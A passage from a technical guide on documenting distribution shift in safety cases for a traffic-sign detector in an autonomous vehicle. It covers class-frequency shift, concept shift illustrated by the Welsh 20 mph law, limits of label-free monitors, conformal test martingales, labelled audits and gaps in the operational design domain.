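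As with the red patches, labelling a small number of frames is more reliable. Among frames in which the detector reports a sign, 66% contain one if signs have doubled and 33% if false positives have risen, so labelling 100 of these frames would show which has happened. It would not reveal hidden signs, because about half the detections are real both before and after signs become hidden. To find those, the operator has to check whether the detector reported the signs whose positions are known from a map.

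### Evidence that error rates change with frequency

Medicine has the longest experience with this assumption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats a test's error rates as stable for practical purposes. But *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which found a significant association between disease prevalence and a test's error rates. In pooled results, the share of healthy people whom the test correctly cleared fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in prevalence.

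These figures do not apply directly to road signs, but they show how sensitive the estimate is. If the false-positive rate rose by 0.5 points when the share of frames containing signs went from 1% to 2%, the formula would estimate that share at 2.5%.

Li and colleagues trained models to classify objects in driving images from Singapore, then applied them to images from Boston. Trailers made up 0.15% of objects in Singapore and 3.8% in Boston, while the share of motorcycles was about a fifth as large in Boston. The researchers produced sets of candidate labels that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. The sets fell short of that rate even when the researchers used the true class frequencies, so they conclude that P(X|Y) had probably changed as well.

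Sets based on confidence regions for the class ratios stayed above 90%. However, Li and colleagues explain that the width of those regions partly compensated for the violation, and that the regions narrow as the sample grows. A method that passes a trial with a small sample could therefore fail once the operator has more data.

The same formula is now common in work on AI judges, which are language models that mark other models' answers. Here π is the share of answers that are really correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on new data, because the judge and its instructions are the same. The formula works well when only the mix of right and wrong answers changes, a case in which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found an average bias below 0.007.

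Correcting for a judge's error rates works badly when those rates change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. The resulting bias grows in proportion to 1/J, where J is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one comparison, the corrected result favoured the worse model with high confidence.

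The stop-sign detector has a J of 0.94, so the formula barely amplifies errors, but even small errors matter because stop signs are rare. An error of 0.95 points in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by about one point, which is minor for a class that occurs in half of all frames but doubles the estimate for one that occurs in 1%. The other checks are therefore still needed even when J is high or the estimator is newer. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), for instance, still assumes that P(X|Y) is the same.

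### Rare and new classes

The formula works for a class only if the model reports it at least occasionally. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic checker that found only about a fifth of the defects in AI agents' work. Where it reported defects in one case in ten, the corrected rate was between 29% and 56%. Where it reported none, no correction could recover the true rate. For a class that the model never reports, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the model's probabilities instead of its final answers, or merging the class with others, though merging lets the operator estimate only the combined frequency.

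The equations have no term for a class that did not exist in development. Suppose a new red sign appears in just under 2% of the frames without a stop sign, and the detector reports half of these as stop signs. The reading rises to 2.88%, and the formula attributes the whole increase to stop signs. If the detector ignores the new sign, the reading barely changes. The formula cannot identify a new class in either case, however many frames the operator collects, so the arrival of a new kind of sign needs its own record.

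### Balanced and realistic test data

One of Hawkins's data requirements, DR4, is for equal numbers of samples of each sign. To meet it, the developers merged some rare wildlife warnings into one class and used only some of the speed-limit signs.

Equal numbers of images per class help developers measure the error rate of each class. If the 52,000 images were divided equally among the 43 classes, each class would have about 240 images in the fifth that the developers set aside for internal testing. A detection rate of 95% would then have a margin of error of about ±2.8 points. If the images followed realistic frequencies instead, a sign that made up 0.1% of the total would have only about ten test images.

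Lipton and colleagues also recommend equal class frequencies in training data when the future frequencies are unknown, because their error bound grows with the ratios of future to training frequencies. With 15 equally common classes, no class can become more than 15 times as common. In the Singapore data, which had 139 trailers among 95,512 objects, trailers could in principle become almost 690 times as common.

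Under a pure prior-probability shift, the error rate for each class carries over to service. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives this for prediction sets, but notes that this result does not show that the overall rate stays constant. Precision, the share of detections that are real, changes with how common each class is. If half the test frames contain a stop sign, 99% of the detector's reports are correct, compared with 49% when signs are in 1% of frames. Hawkins's main performance measure, mean average precision, includes precision, so an unchanged detector could reach the required 0.90 on balanced data and fall below it in service.

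The model's stated confidence has the same problem. When class frequencies change and P(X|Y) does not, the correct odds change by the same factor as the odds of the class itself:

$$\text{odds in service} = \text{odds in development} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{service}} / (1-\pi_{\text{service}})}{\pi_{\text{dev}} / (1-\pi_{\text{dev}})}$$

Suppose a well-calibrated model was trained on data in which half the frames contained a stop sign, and it is 99% confident that a given frame contains one, which is odds of 99 to 1. If 1% of frames in service contain a stop sign, the odds become even and the correct confidence is 50%. If 0.1% do, the correct confidence is 9%.

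Hawkins says that verification data, the independent set for the final tests, should not be balanced in the way development data is. The reasons, given in a later section, cover the need for extra images of fog, poor light and obscured signs, but not class frequencies. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) similarly recommends that verification data focus on challenging conditions. Such a set is good for finding weaknesses, but its overall error rate does not predict the rate in service. Under the AMLAS guidance, developers should also justify any imbalance between classes. Developers who make a claim about precision in service should equally have to justify using balanced data.

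The right class frequencies therefore depend on the claim:

| Claim | Suitable test data |
|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 95% of the signs in each class. | Equal numbers per class, so that each rate is precise enough |
| At least 40% of reported stop signs are real. | Class frequencies as in service, or results reweighted to match them |
| The vehicle misses at most one stop sign per 1,000 miles. | A miss rate per sign from any set with enough stop signs, and a separate count of signs on the routes |
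| The detector works in the worst permitted fog. | Many foggy frames, whatever their share in service |

Reweighting by class cannot make up for kinds of frame that are missing from the dataset. With a dataset of only traffic signs, one can measure how often the detector confuses a no-entry sign with a stop sign, but not how often it falsely reports a stop sign on an ordinary street with trees and advertising boards.

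### A specimen record

In this record, 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles correspond to stop signs appearing in 1% of frames, and that percentage rises with the number of signs per mile. The monitored condition has two thresholds because too many signs would push misses over the limit and too few would make the detections unreliable.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | The number of stop signs on the planned routes rises or falls. |
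| Class | Prior-probability shift. P(Y) changes. P(X\|Y) stays fixed, because new signs have the same design as the old ones and stand in similar places. The record covers only the 43 known classes. |
| Claim 1 | The vehicle misses at most one stop sign per 1,000 miles. |
| Evidence for claim 1 | On the planned routes, the detector missed 10 of 1,000 signs, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1.7%. The map shows 50 signs per 1,000 miles, weighted by planned mileage. Expected misses: at most 0.85. |
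| Claim 2 | At least 40% of the frames in which the detector reports a stop sign contain one. The decision component relies on this. |
| Evidence for claim 2 | Detection rate 95% on 1,000 frames and false-positive rate 1% on 10,000, all from the planned routes. With signs in 1% of frames, 49% of detections are real, or 44% at the unfavourable ends of both intervals. |
| Assumption | The highway authorities will publish the position of every new stop sign before installing it. Owner: the operator's head of route planning. Next review: 1 June 2027. |
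| Monitored condition | Stop signs per 1,000 miles driven, recalculated weekly from the map. Above 55 or below 43, the operator changes the routes within 7 days to bring the figure back into range. |
| Second monitored condition | The share of frames with a stop sign according to the map, compared with the share estimated from the detector's outputs over the last 30 days. If they differ by more than 0.5 percentage points, the operator labels 100 detections and checks the detector's output at 100 mapped signs within 7 days. |
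| Deficit 1 (mild) | The map may omit some signs. At the threshold of 55, claim 1 still holds if the map omits one sign in 20. Action: compare the map with a recorded drive along each route before release. |
| Deficit 2 (severe) | New signs may be harder to see than the old ones, or may appear together with more objects that resemble them. Action: measure both error rates again on any route where the number of signs has risen by a fifth. |
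| Deficit 3 (ignorance) | Nobody knows how the detector will respond to a kind of sign that did not exist in development. The second monitored condition may react to such a sign but cannot identify it. |

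## Recording concept shift

The records for weather and for the number of stop signs include monitors that work on unlabelled frames. These monitors can miss a change in the correct answer if the frames look the same as before. The record for concept shift therefore has to describe this gap in monitoring, including how long a change could go unnoticed and how many errors it could cause in that time.

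### Identical inputs with different correct answers

A round white sign with a red border and the number 50 means 50 km/h in Germany and 50 mph in Britain. If a component trained on German images to report speed limits in km/h were used in Britain, it would report a 50 mph limit as 50 km/h, or about 31 mph, and the vehicle would hold up traffic. Moving a component from Britain to Germany would be more dangerous, because it would report 80 km/h where the limit is 50.

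This is a concept shift only if Y is the speed limit. If Y is the number on the sign, the correct output is 50 in both countries, and the premise about units belongs to whichever component converts the number into a speed.

The correct answer can also change over time in one place. On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on restricted roads from 30 to 20 mph. Restricted roads have street lights no more than 200 yards apart, according to Senedd Research, the Welsh parliament's research service. The Welsh Government's *Guidance on the proposed amendments to the Traffic Signs Regulations* (2023) explains that the street lights replace repeater signs, which remind drivers of the limit along a road. So for a frame that showed a street with these lights and no signs, the correct answer was normally 30 mph on 16 September and 20 mph the next day.

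Some signs and markings changed as well:

| Sign or marking | Change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph signs at the start of restricted roads | Replacement with 20 mph signs, or removal where the adjoining road already had a 20 mph limit | No separate deadline |
| 30 mph markings on restricted roads, and 30 mph "speed camera ahead" signs | Removal | 17 September 2023 |
| 20 mph zone signs, and 20 mph repeater signs on lit roads | Removal | 17 September 2024 |
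| 20 mph repeater markings on lit roads | Removal | 17 September 2028 |
| 30 mph repeater signs on lit roads that keep a 30 mph limit | Newly permitted | None |
| Signs for the end of a traffic-calmed area, for speed cameras on 20 mph roads and for newly imposed 20 mph limits | New designs | None |

One change in the law therefore caused several kinds of shift for a component that reports the speed limit. The lit street without signs is a concept shift. Taking down repeater signs on a street that already had a 20 mph limit changes the image but not the limit, as in a covariate shift. The new designs are a support mismatch, because they did not exist when the training images were collected.

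The law also changed before some of the signs did. Ceredigion County Council's *Look out for the new 20mph signs in Ceredigion this weekend* (2023) announced that staff would start changing the signs on 17 September and need several days to finish. Until then, a 30 mph sign could still be standing on a road with a 20 mph limit.

### Why a monitor without labels cannot detect a pure concept shift

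The proof takes four steps.

1. A monitor without labels takes a batch of inputs and calculates a number from them, T = g(X₁, …, Xₙ). The model's predictions and its confidence are also calculated from the inputs, so a monitor that uses them is still a function of the inputs.
2. The monitor raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold t.
3. If the distribution of the inputs is the same before and after the shift, so is the distribution of T. Therefore

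$$P_{\text{after}}(T > t) = P_{\text{before}}(T > t)$$

4. The left-hand side is the detection rate and the right-hand side is the false-alarm rate, so the two are equal.

A monitor set to give false alarms on 5% of batches will still raise an alarm on only 5% of batches after the law changes. Lowering the threshold raises the alarm rate equally before and after the change. This is true even if the monitor uses randomness, as long as the randomness does not depend on the labels.

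The proof also covers a second model that checks the first. If both models are fixed, their disagreement depends only on the inputs, so it cannot reveal a pure concept shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists disagreement between models as a way to detect concept drift. Disagreement could reveal a pure concept shift if someone had trained the second model on newer labels, but the information would then come from those labels.

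Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states the limit in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If δ is this distance between batches of inputs before and after the shift, then

$$\text{detection rate} \leq \text{false-alarm rate} + \delta$$

In a pure concept shift, δ is zero. Sanderink points out that this requires the whole batch to have the same distribution as before, not just each input separately. A change in the order of the frames, for example, could be detectable even if each frame were as likely as before.

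By the same formula, a slight change in the inputs does little to help a monitor detect the shift. Suppose the distributions of single frames differ by 0.0001 and a batch has 1,000 independent frames. Then δ is at most 0.1, and a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the shift in at most 15% of batches.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits this result to a 2010 paper by Žliobaitė and adds that it may be possible to trace a gradual change without labels. If two groups of inputs slowly swap places, P(X) can be the same at the start and the end but different in between, and a monitor could follow the movement. An abrupt change, such as a speed limit that changes at midnight, has no intermediate stage to follow.

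### Experiments with changed labels

Nguyen and colleagues tested the limit on CALD, their disagreement-based monitor for tabular models. They left the inputs unchanged and swapped the class labels according to a fixed scheme, so that previously correct answers became wrong. In a separate test, they produced a prior-probability shift. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

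| Dataset | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, new class frequencies | AUROC, changed labels | Fall in accuracy from changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| UCI Heart | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 52 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |

On nine of the ten datasets, changing the labels moved AUROC by at most 0.03 but lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points. The experiment used one model and only two random seeds, but this matters little because the proof predicts the result.

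Covertype is the exception, at 0.79. Nguyen and colleagues explain that their way of sampling this dataset by class slightly changed the inputs along with the labels, and CALD responded to the change in inputs. When a supplier claims that a label-free monitor detected a concept shift in a trial, a reviewer should consider that the trial may have changed the inputs by accident, in which case the detection rate won't carry over to service.

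Other kinds of monitor fail in the same way. Solozobov changed the labels in a dataset of 1.37 million loans and found no change in four monitors, which tracked the input features, the model's scores, its confidence and the entropy of its predictions. Sanderink obtained an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on relabelled images, whereas the same method reached 0.955 on corrupted images. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) used artificial data streams in which the rule for the correct answer changed halfway through. A detector that trained a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones missed every such change.

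### How often the inputs change as well

The proof applies only if the input distribution stays the same, but in practice a concept shift often comes with some change in the inputs. If the inputs always changed too, an input monitor might still give a useful warning.

Concept shift is common, at least in tabular data about people and traffic. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 169 cases in which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy when applied to a new setting, usually another state or city. Changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of these cases (the paper's introduction gives 80%). In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the study to 8 datasets and 172 pairs of distributions, and still found concept shift the most prevalent kind.

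*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Reweighting by input frequency recovered at most 15% of the lost performance on real data, but the paper suggests that the samples were probably too small for the reweighting to work well.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main cause of concept shift. They expect strong concept shifts to be less likely in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to choose the label. This is reassuring for a stop-sign detector, but the labelling rules can still change without any change in the images. Teams that work with images should therefore watch laws and definitions most closely, while teams that predict income or illness should focus on outcomes.

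Both kinds of change can also occur together. When Liu and colleagues moved a model of health-insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana, accuracy fell by 16.5 points. They attributed 62% of the drop to a change in P(Y|X) and the rest to a change in the inputs. In a stream of insect measurements that Oda studied, each of the five documented changes altered both the inputs and the relation between inputs and labels.

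So an input monitor will sometimes raise an alarm during a concept shift, but the alarm is poor support for a safety argument. Its strength depends on how far the inputs have moved, which may be unrelated to how many correct answers have changed. The alarm can also come too late, as it could have in Ceredigion, where the new signs went up after the law had changed. And it can suggest the wrong explanation. An analyst who noticed more 20 mph signs in Wales might adjust the expected frequency of each sign, and the component would still report 30 mph on lit streets without signs.

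### Watching the law and recording the missing variable

The Welsh ministers made the order for the new limit on 13 July 2022, 14 months before it took effect. Anyone who checked new legislation once a month would have had more than a year to prepare, and would not have needed to label any frames to detect the change. The details of the signs came later. In August 2023, the Welsh Government was still saying that ministers would make the amended sign regulations in time for 17 September.

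The operator has to monitor local orders as well as national legislation, because highway authorities can make exceptions for individual roads by traffic regulation order. According to a Welsh Government web page first published in 2021 and since updated, these authorities are reassessing limits after suggestions from the public in 2024. Official bulletins can help. For instance, *Update; Change to 20mph speed limit across Wales* announced the new limit and an immediate change to the online Highway Code.

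Monitoring should also cover definitions that the developer controls. If the labelling team decides that a sign partly hidden by a tree no longer counts, the correct output changes just as it would under a new law.

Recording a missing variable can also help, as with the service roads in the earlier example. For the sign that reads 50, the missing variable is the country. For the Welsh streets, it would be the legal limit from a map, but the map has to be current. Which?'s *Wales introduces 20mph default speed limit* told drivers to follow the signs because sat navs and in-car displays might still show the old limits. Using a map therefore replaces the premise about the law with a premise about how quickly the supplier updates the map.

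### Delayed outcomes

For some systems, the outcome eventually provides the correct label, so nobody has to be paid to label the data. According to Solozobov, it takes 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower repaid a consumer loan. No statistical method can avoid this wait if the outcome is the only source of information. Oda's monitor, which compares labelled data from two periods, detected a concept shift after about 1,300 cases when labels arrived immediately, and after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late.

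Partial outcomes can shorten the wait to detect concept shift. Sanderink studied a model that ranks shares by their expected returns over 20 days. A monitor based on the model's own uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying bad days, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Checking the ranking against returns before the full period had passed gave an AUROC of 0.796. It also gave warning a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of final results did.

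Observed outcomes can be a biased sample. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can miss a change among them however long it waits.

For a traffic-sign component, outcomes are of little use because most misread speed limits have no recorded consequence, so the operator has to buy labels instead.

### Conformal test martingales

Once labels arrive, whether from outcomes or from labellers, the operator needs a rule for deciding that errors have become unusual. Checking an ordinary statistical test every week causes extra false alarms, because each check is another chance of one. A conformal test martingale avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the standard version roughly as follows:

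1. When the label of a case arrives, calculate how wrong the model was, for example as the distance between the predicted and the correct value.
2. Calculate the share of cases so far, including this one, with an error at least as large, breaking ties at random. While nothing has changed, this p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Start with a stake of 1 and bet on each p-value before calculating it. The result multiplies the stake by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1 for a bet on small values, 1 for a bet on large values and 0 for no bet.
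4. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches a chosen level c.

While nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the stake has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. If the alarm is set at c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. After a harmful shift, large errors become common and p-values become small. A bet on small values multiplies the stake by 1.4 when p is 0.1, so 14 such cases in a row are enough to trigger the alarm.

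The method needs the true label for every case, but it is fast when a shift affects many cases. With the false-alarm probability set at 1%, Prinster and colleagues detected concept shifts in three tabular datasets after an average of 116 to 190 labelled cases. A method that tracks the error rate directly took more than three times as long. At 50 labels a week, collecting that many cases takes two to four weeks, plus the time each label takes to arrive.

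A shift that affects few cases takes much longer to detect. Suppose an amendment makes 4% of the answers wrong, giving those cases p-values near 0, and leaves the rest unchanged. A bettor who always used ε = −1 would eventually lose almost the whole stake. The bets on the other 96% of cases are fair, but their results multiply, so a gain of 40% and a loss of 40% together leave only 84% of the stake. These losses outweigh the gains from the 4%. Even with the best fixed ε, about −0.2, the stake would take about 2,000 labelled cases to reach 100. A rule that paid more for very small p-values would be faster.

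WATCH adds weights so that a mild covariate shift does not set off the alarm. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, WATCH diagnoses a concept shift, and if both do, it diagnoses an extreme covariate shift. This rule is risky when inputs and answers change together. In Wales, the new signs could have triggered the input martingale and the new limit the main one, and WATCH would have diagnosed an extreme covariate shift. The operator should therefore check the current law after either diagnosis. Oda's monitor has the safer default here, because it reports a concept shift whenever its test for one is positive, even if the inputs have also changed.

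Oda also compared the two methods, using a re-implementation of WATCH. The re-implementation detected one kind of concept shift within 51 cases but missed three of five shifts of another kind. It also raised false alarms on two of the five streams without any shift, at every threshold tried. Oda's own monitor missed no shifts and raised no false alarms, but it needed 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a shift. Because Oda designed the competing method and did few runs, these results justify testing WATCH on one's own data but not rejecting it.

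Anyone citing the false-alarm guarantee in a safety argument should cite the current version of the paper, because the first four versions omitted a necessary condition from the theorem that the weighted method relies on. Prinster and colleagues have corrected the theorem and report that the correction does not affect their practical claims or experiments.

### What a labelled audit can find, and how soon

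In a labelled audit, the operator regularly draws a random sample of cases and has people establish the correct answers. Suppose a component reports the speed limit 10,000 times a week, and a change in the law makes 1% of its answers wrong. Assume for simplicity that all its answers were right before. The probability that a sample of n cases contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so for a 95% chance of finding one,

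$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The operator needs 299 labels, which takes six weeks at 50 a week. If each label arrives four weeks after its frame, the total is ten weeks. By then the component has given about 10 × 10,000 × 1% = 1,000 wrong answers. On average the audit finds an error sooner, after about 100 labels and 600 wrong answers, but a safety argument should use the more cautious figure.

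A larger change is quicker to find but causes more errors:

| Share of answers that become wrong | Labels needed | Weeks until discovery | Wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 64 | 640 |
| 1% | 299 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 4.6 | 4,600 |
| 20% | 14 | 4.3 | 8,600 |

About 600 errors in every row occur while the operator collects enough labels, because a rarer error takes proportionally longer to find. The rest come from the four-week delay, and their number grows with the size of the change. Buying 100 labels a week instead of 50 would save about 300 errors in both the 1% row and the 20% row. Cutting the delay to one week would also save 300 errors in the 1% row, but 6,000 in the 20% row. An operator who is worried about large changes should therefore pay for faster labels before buying more.

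If a component already makes errors, a single error in the audit is not evidence of concept shift. The stop-sign detector normally misses 4.7% of frames, and the amended regulations in the earlier example raised this to about 8.5%. To distinguish those two rates reliably, the operator needs between 450 and 500 labels, which takes nine to ten weeks at 50 a week. The operator can detect the shift much sooner if the auditors also record whether the labelling instructions give the wrong answer for a frame under current law. This should normally never happen, so a single case is evidence of a shift. If it happens in 4% of frames, 74 labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

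For the same reason, auditors must label each frame according to the law in force on the date it was recorded, not the old labelling instructions. An auditor in Wales who followed instructions from 2022 would have marked a lit street without signs as 30 mph, agreed with the component and found no error, however many frames they checked.

The sample can also concentrate on the cases most likely to be affected. If the overall error rate is 1% and all the errors occur in a tenth of the frames, such as lit streets without signs, the error rate in that group is 10%. Then 29 labels from the group are about as likely to include an error as 299 from all frames. This only helps detect changes somebody has anticipated, so part of the sample should remain random.

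### A specimen deficit record

This record is for the same speed-limit component. Its exposure figures do not account for the compensating measures that use the map or the legal watch.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | For every kind of frame, the speed limit in the labelling instructions is the limit in force on the planned routes. |
| Why it is unobservable | A change in the law can alter the correct limit without altering the frames. A monitor that uses only frames would then raise alarms exactly as often as before. |
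| Possible causes | A new default limit, a traffic regulation order for a single road, a route into a country with different units, or a new definition in the labelling instructions. |
| Worst detection delay | 10 weeks, with 95% probability, for a change that makes 1% of the reported limits wrong (299 labels at 50 a week, plus 4 weeks for labelling). For a change that affects 0.1%, 64 weeks. |
| Exposure meanwhile | About 1,000 wrong limits if 1% are affected, and about 8,600 if 20% are, which is the largest change the developer considers plausible. |
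| Compensating measures | The compliance team checks national legislation and local traffic orders every week. Auditors label 50 random frames a week from the law in force. If the camera and the map give different limits, the vehicle uses the lower one. |
| Owner | The operator's head of compliance |
| Expiry date | 1 June 2027. After this date, no claim may rely on the premise until the owner has reviewed and renewed the record. |

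The expiry date is especially important for concept shift, because an input monitor may never prompt anyone to reopen the entry. The exposure figures give a reviewer a specific estimate to accept or reject. If 8,600 wrong limits would be intolerable, the developer has to shorten the labelling delay, reduce the number of vehicles or show that the map would prevent most of the harm. The last option requires evidence that the map's supplier learns of changes independently of the compliance team. Otherwise, one overlooked order could make both the camera's limit and the map's limit wrong.

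### Why "no drift detected" is not evidence

A developer might add to this record that the input monitor has run for a year and detected no drift. That is not evidence about pure concept shift, which changes the relationship between inputs and labels but leaves the input distribution unchanged. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate raises no alarm on 95% of batches whether or not that relationship has changed. The absence of alarms therefore should not alter anyone's estimate of whether it has changed, however long the monitor has run.

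An audit that finds no errors is evidence against concept shift. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a change has made 1% of the answers wrong, and otherwise expects no errors. If the change had happened, an audit of 299 random frames would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. If it had not, the audit would certainly find none. An audit without errors should therefore lower the reviewer's estimate from 10% to about 0.6%. This estimate applies only to the period the frames were sampled from, and the most recent frames are four weeks old when their labels arrive.

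The word "drift" can mislead readers because it covers two kinds of change. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains that "real drift" usually means a change in P(Y|X) and "virtual drift" a change in P(X). A tool that uses only inputs may correctly report "no drift", meaning no virtual drift, and a reader may wrongly conclude that there is no real drift either.

An input monitor's result belongs in the covariate-shift record, which might read, "From January to March 2027, the daily test of image brightness and weather found no change from the release data. The test had a 90% chance of detecting a rise in fog from 5% to 8% of frames." The concept-shift record should cite the legal checks and the labelled audits, with their dates and sample sizes.

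## Recording what the operational design domain leaves out

The weather, the number of stop signs and the law each have a record because somebody thought of them. The description of the operational design domain (ODD) can also be incomplete, in three ways:

- **An attribute that nobody listed.** Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball.
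- **A range that is too narrow.** The stop-sign detector's robustness requirement covers signs that are up to 50% obscured, but ivy may hide 70% of a sign on the planned routes.
- **A combination that nobody sampled.** Heavy rain, low sun and a badly damaged sign may each appear in the data, but never in the same image.

Even a small error in a range can matter. SR1 applies to every frame with a stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres, however much ivy covers the sign. Suppose the detector finds 95.3% of signs that are at most half hidden and misses all the others. If more than about 0.3% of those frames show a sign that is over half hidden, the detector violates SR1.

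### Leaving the domain or meeting a gap inside it

Hodge and colleagues draw a diagram of nested regions. The outermost, W, is everything the system could encounter. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model represents. M has gaps, labelled B, where training failed. The table shows which regions the Chinese sign and the rare European sign from the earlier example belong to. It also gives an example for B and a suitable remedy for each case.

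| Region | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside C | A Chinese sign | Recognise that the vehicle has left the domain, and respond safely |
| Inside C, outside M | A rare European sign with few training images | Collect more images |
| B, a gap inside M | A sign the model never learned, because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score | Train the model differently |

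An out-of-distribution detector could raise the same alarm in all three cases, although the safety argument covers only the last two. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore treats "in-domain" and "in-distribution" as separate conditions and relies on the system's architecture to ensure that inputs meet both.

The boundary of C depends only on listed attributes, so an attribute that nobody listed has no clear place in the diagram. For example, if the description does not mention what holds a stop sign up, a sign in a road worker's hand is inside C. Omitting an attribute makes the domain larger, because the safety claim then covers every value of that attribute, tested or not. If the developer instead declared anything unlisted to be outside the domain, the vehicle would have to recognise that it had left the domain from an attribute that nobody had designed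 it to check.

### Specifying and validating the domain

The detector's ODD follows the structure of ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which arranges attributes in a hierarchy under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Working through a standard list can remind a developer to consider conditions such as airborne particles. ASAM, another standards body, publishes OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODD descriptions.

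ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which the vehicle will be used. It states that no practical ODD definition will cover everything in the target domain. It therefore calls for an objectively defined boundary and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle crosses it.

The standard also requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD. This can reveal a condition that the ODD lists but no scenario tests, but not a condition missing from both. To find conditions missing from both, somebody has to compare the ODD with the target domain, for instance by driving the planned routes and noting everything the ODD doesn't describe.

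The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "Operational Domain Model". Two claims in version 1.1, from July 2026, correspond to the first two omissions. Claim G1.5 is that the model includes every element that may affect safe operation, and claim G1.3 is that it specifies each element in enough detail.

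The guidance uses an office robot to show how a model can have too little detail. A model that lists only "walls" omits their material, and a laser scanner may not detect a translucent wall. A model for a shuttle bus may need to list "children" and "adults" separately, because "people" hides differences that affect safety. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

SACE's evidence for G1.5 is a validation report, but SACE gives little detail on how to validate the model. It gives more detail on validating operating scenarios, and suggests review by a range of experienced people, simulations to help them understand the scenarios, and comparison with field data. All three methods would also suit a list of attributes.

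Another method is to derive the attributes from hazards. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace its causes back to basic events. The conditions behind those events, such as fog, sun angle and speed, become attributes with units and limits. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres per hour, whereas the BSI table gives only "high".

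They also refine the limits automatically from simulation results, and somebody needs to check the output. One of their rules, for fast driving in heavy rain, puts fog values up to 2,615 inside the domain and higher values outside. Their table defines fog as visibility in metres, so the rule apparently excludes clearer air.

The detector's errors can also reveal a missing attribute. Suppose it misses the sign in 16 of 1,000 frames taken in ideal conditions, and in 9 of those 16 the sign is on a temporary stand. If only 20 of the 1,000 frames show a sign on a temporary stand, the detector misses 45% of those signs and 0.7% of the rest. The description should then include the type of support.

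### Why the evidence is mainly qualitative

Burton and Herd base their explanation on work by Dow, which treats a probability as measurable only if people know the full range of possible outcomes and the structure that produces them. When the claim is that an ODD is complete, that range is itself in doubt. Nobody can show that a description is "98% complete" without counting everything that belongs in it.

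Burton and Herd therefore classify a standard vocabulary as inherently qualitative evidence. Uncertainty can still remain at the highest of their four levels, where reliable numbers are no longer possible. Known causes of error and observations from the road can increase confidence, but collecting enough of them may take a long time in a complex environment. One remedy is to restrict the environment, for example by keeping the vehicle to fixed routes so that someone can photograph every stop sign on them.

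A claim of sufficient completeness is easier to check if it describes how people looked for missing attributes. "The description includes all relevant attributes" gives an assessor nothing to examine. A better claim would be "Two outside reviewers compared the description with ISO 34503 and with logs of 2,000 miles on the planned routes. They found no new attributes in the last 500 miles." This does not prove that the list is complete, but an assessor can ask who the reviewers were and whether 500 miles is enough.

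### Counting the combinations

Hawkins lists six features that affect the stop-sign detector. Rain, fog and glare angle have four values each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage have three. The number of combinations is

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

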